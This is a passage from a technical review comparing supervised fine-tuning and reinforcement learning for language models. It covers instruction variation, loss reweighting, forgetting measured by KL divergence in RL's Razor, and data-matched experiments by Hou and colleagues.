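When the instruction is the same in every training example, a model can ignore it without increasing its cross-entropy loss. Lin and colleagues therefore kept the loss and varied the instructions. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves and explained them in the prompt, and the card game used several values for the face cards. Performance under unseen instructions improved greatly, while performance on ordinary problems changed little.

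Varied instructions did not help with harder problems, such as larger grids or five cards instead of four. For these, Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the example answers. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on their tests. But the reasoning came from a model that had itself been trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT was partly imitating the results of RL. Varying the instructions also requires knowing which ones might change, whereas RL in Chu and colleagues' experiments handled the new rules without such variation.

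Other researchers have changed the loss instead. As Lin and colleagues describe it, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat SFT as a flawed form of RL and reweight its loss to improve generalisation. The flaw is visible if one writes the gradient of log π(y*) for an example answer y* as an average over the model's own answers:

∇log π(y*) = E_(y∼π)[ (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0)/π(y*) · ∇log π(y) ]

The SFT gradient looks like an RL gradient in which the reward for copying the example exactly is divided by π(y*), the probability the model assigns to the example. If that probability is 0.01, the reward is multiplied by 100, so SFT pushes the model hardest towards text to which it assigns low probability. Multiplying the loss by π(y*), treated as a constant, removes the extra factor. The gradient then equals that of 1 − π(y*), the absolute error on the probability. This loss is not a proper scoring rule,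 so it is better suited to tasks that need only one good answer than to tasks that need accurate probabilities.

Lin and colleagues also tried a mild restriction that kept the model close to its starting point. It worked better than SFT on bare answers but less well than varied instructions, and it slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary problems.

### Training on the model's own text

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings. As RL improved the new skill, the other scores hardly changed. At similar performance on the new task, SFT lost more of the old abilities, especially after training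 on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

The loss of old abilities depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a small image task, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the model. In the language models, it explained 71%. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well.

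The image task shows why the source of the labels matters. The network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives probability 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "2" and 0.4 to odd digits. Keeping only its correct answers raises the probabilities of "4" and "2" to 0.83 and 0.17, a divergence of 0.51 from the original. A teacher who labels every even digit "2" also gets perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 2.30. RL tends towards the first solution because it starts from the network's own answers, whereas SFT learns whichever solution the labels contain.

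Shenfeld and colleagues proved that among the perfectly accurate models, RL reaches the one closest to the starting model, under assumptions that large networks do not generally satisfy. Their experiments separate the loss from the text more directly:

| Training method, on science questions | Source of the text | Wrong answers used? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | The model itself | Yes | Low |
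| Cross-entropy on the model's own correct answers | The model itself | No | Low |
| SFT | Fixed examples | No | High |
| SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers | Fixed examples | Yes | High |

The source of the text predicts forgetting in all four cases, but the use of wrong answers does not. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also caused no more forgetting than RL. In the image task, SFT on the labels closest to the original network's predictions caused less forgetting than RL. Cross-entropy alone therefore does not cause the forgetting.

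The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same contrast in terms of two divergences. SFT averages over a fixed set of human answers, and RL averages over the model's own answers. The objective and the data are hard to separate here, because under RL the training text changes as the model does.

These results may also help explain why Chu and colleagues' model lost its ability to follow relative directions during the extra SFT, much as CLIP lost accuracy on sketches after training on ImageNet photographs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only moderately sized models, and they do not know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities.

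### Equal amounts of text

RL usually also has more text to learn from. Hou, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem led to a lower score, but SFT worked better with answers from the RL-trained model than with answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model.

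Some of the scores probably reflect answer format more than reasoning quality. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on the larger model's answers. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1%, so the model probably failed to give its answers in the expected format. On another set of reasoning problems, the same two versions scored 42.9% and 42.1%.

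RL had produced eight answers per problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT data to match. With as many correct answers as RL had used, about 39,600, SFT came close to RL on the general tasks. When they added 98,600 wrong answers to match RL's total, SFT did as well as RL. Many of the wrong answers contain correct intermediate steps, which may explain why imitating them helps. SFT on a mixture with 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger model did better than RL.

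Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help by including rare ways to solve problems. They had another language model label the methods used in each answer and found 138. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often on the general tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the explanation in the data, and proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap between RL and SFT in models that read both images and text.

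These results show more clearly that SFT can match RL than that it can beat it. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5, and the best mixture took 50% of its answers from the RL-trained model instead of 90%. Hou and colleagues also compared the mixtures on the test tasks, which favours whichever happened to do best. SFT on the larger model's answers alone scored 39.7. Training with cross-entropy could therefore pass on the generalisation that RL had achieved, but in these experiments it did so best when the RL-trained model had written much of the training text.
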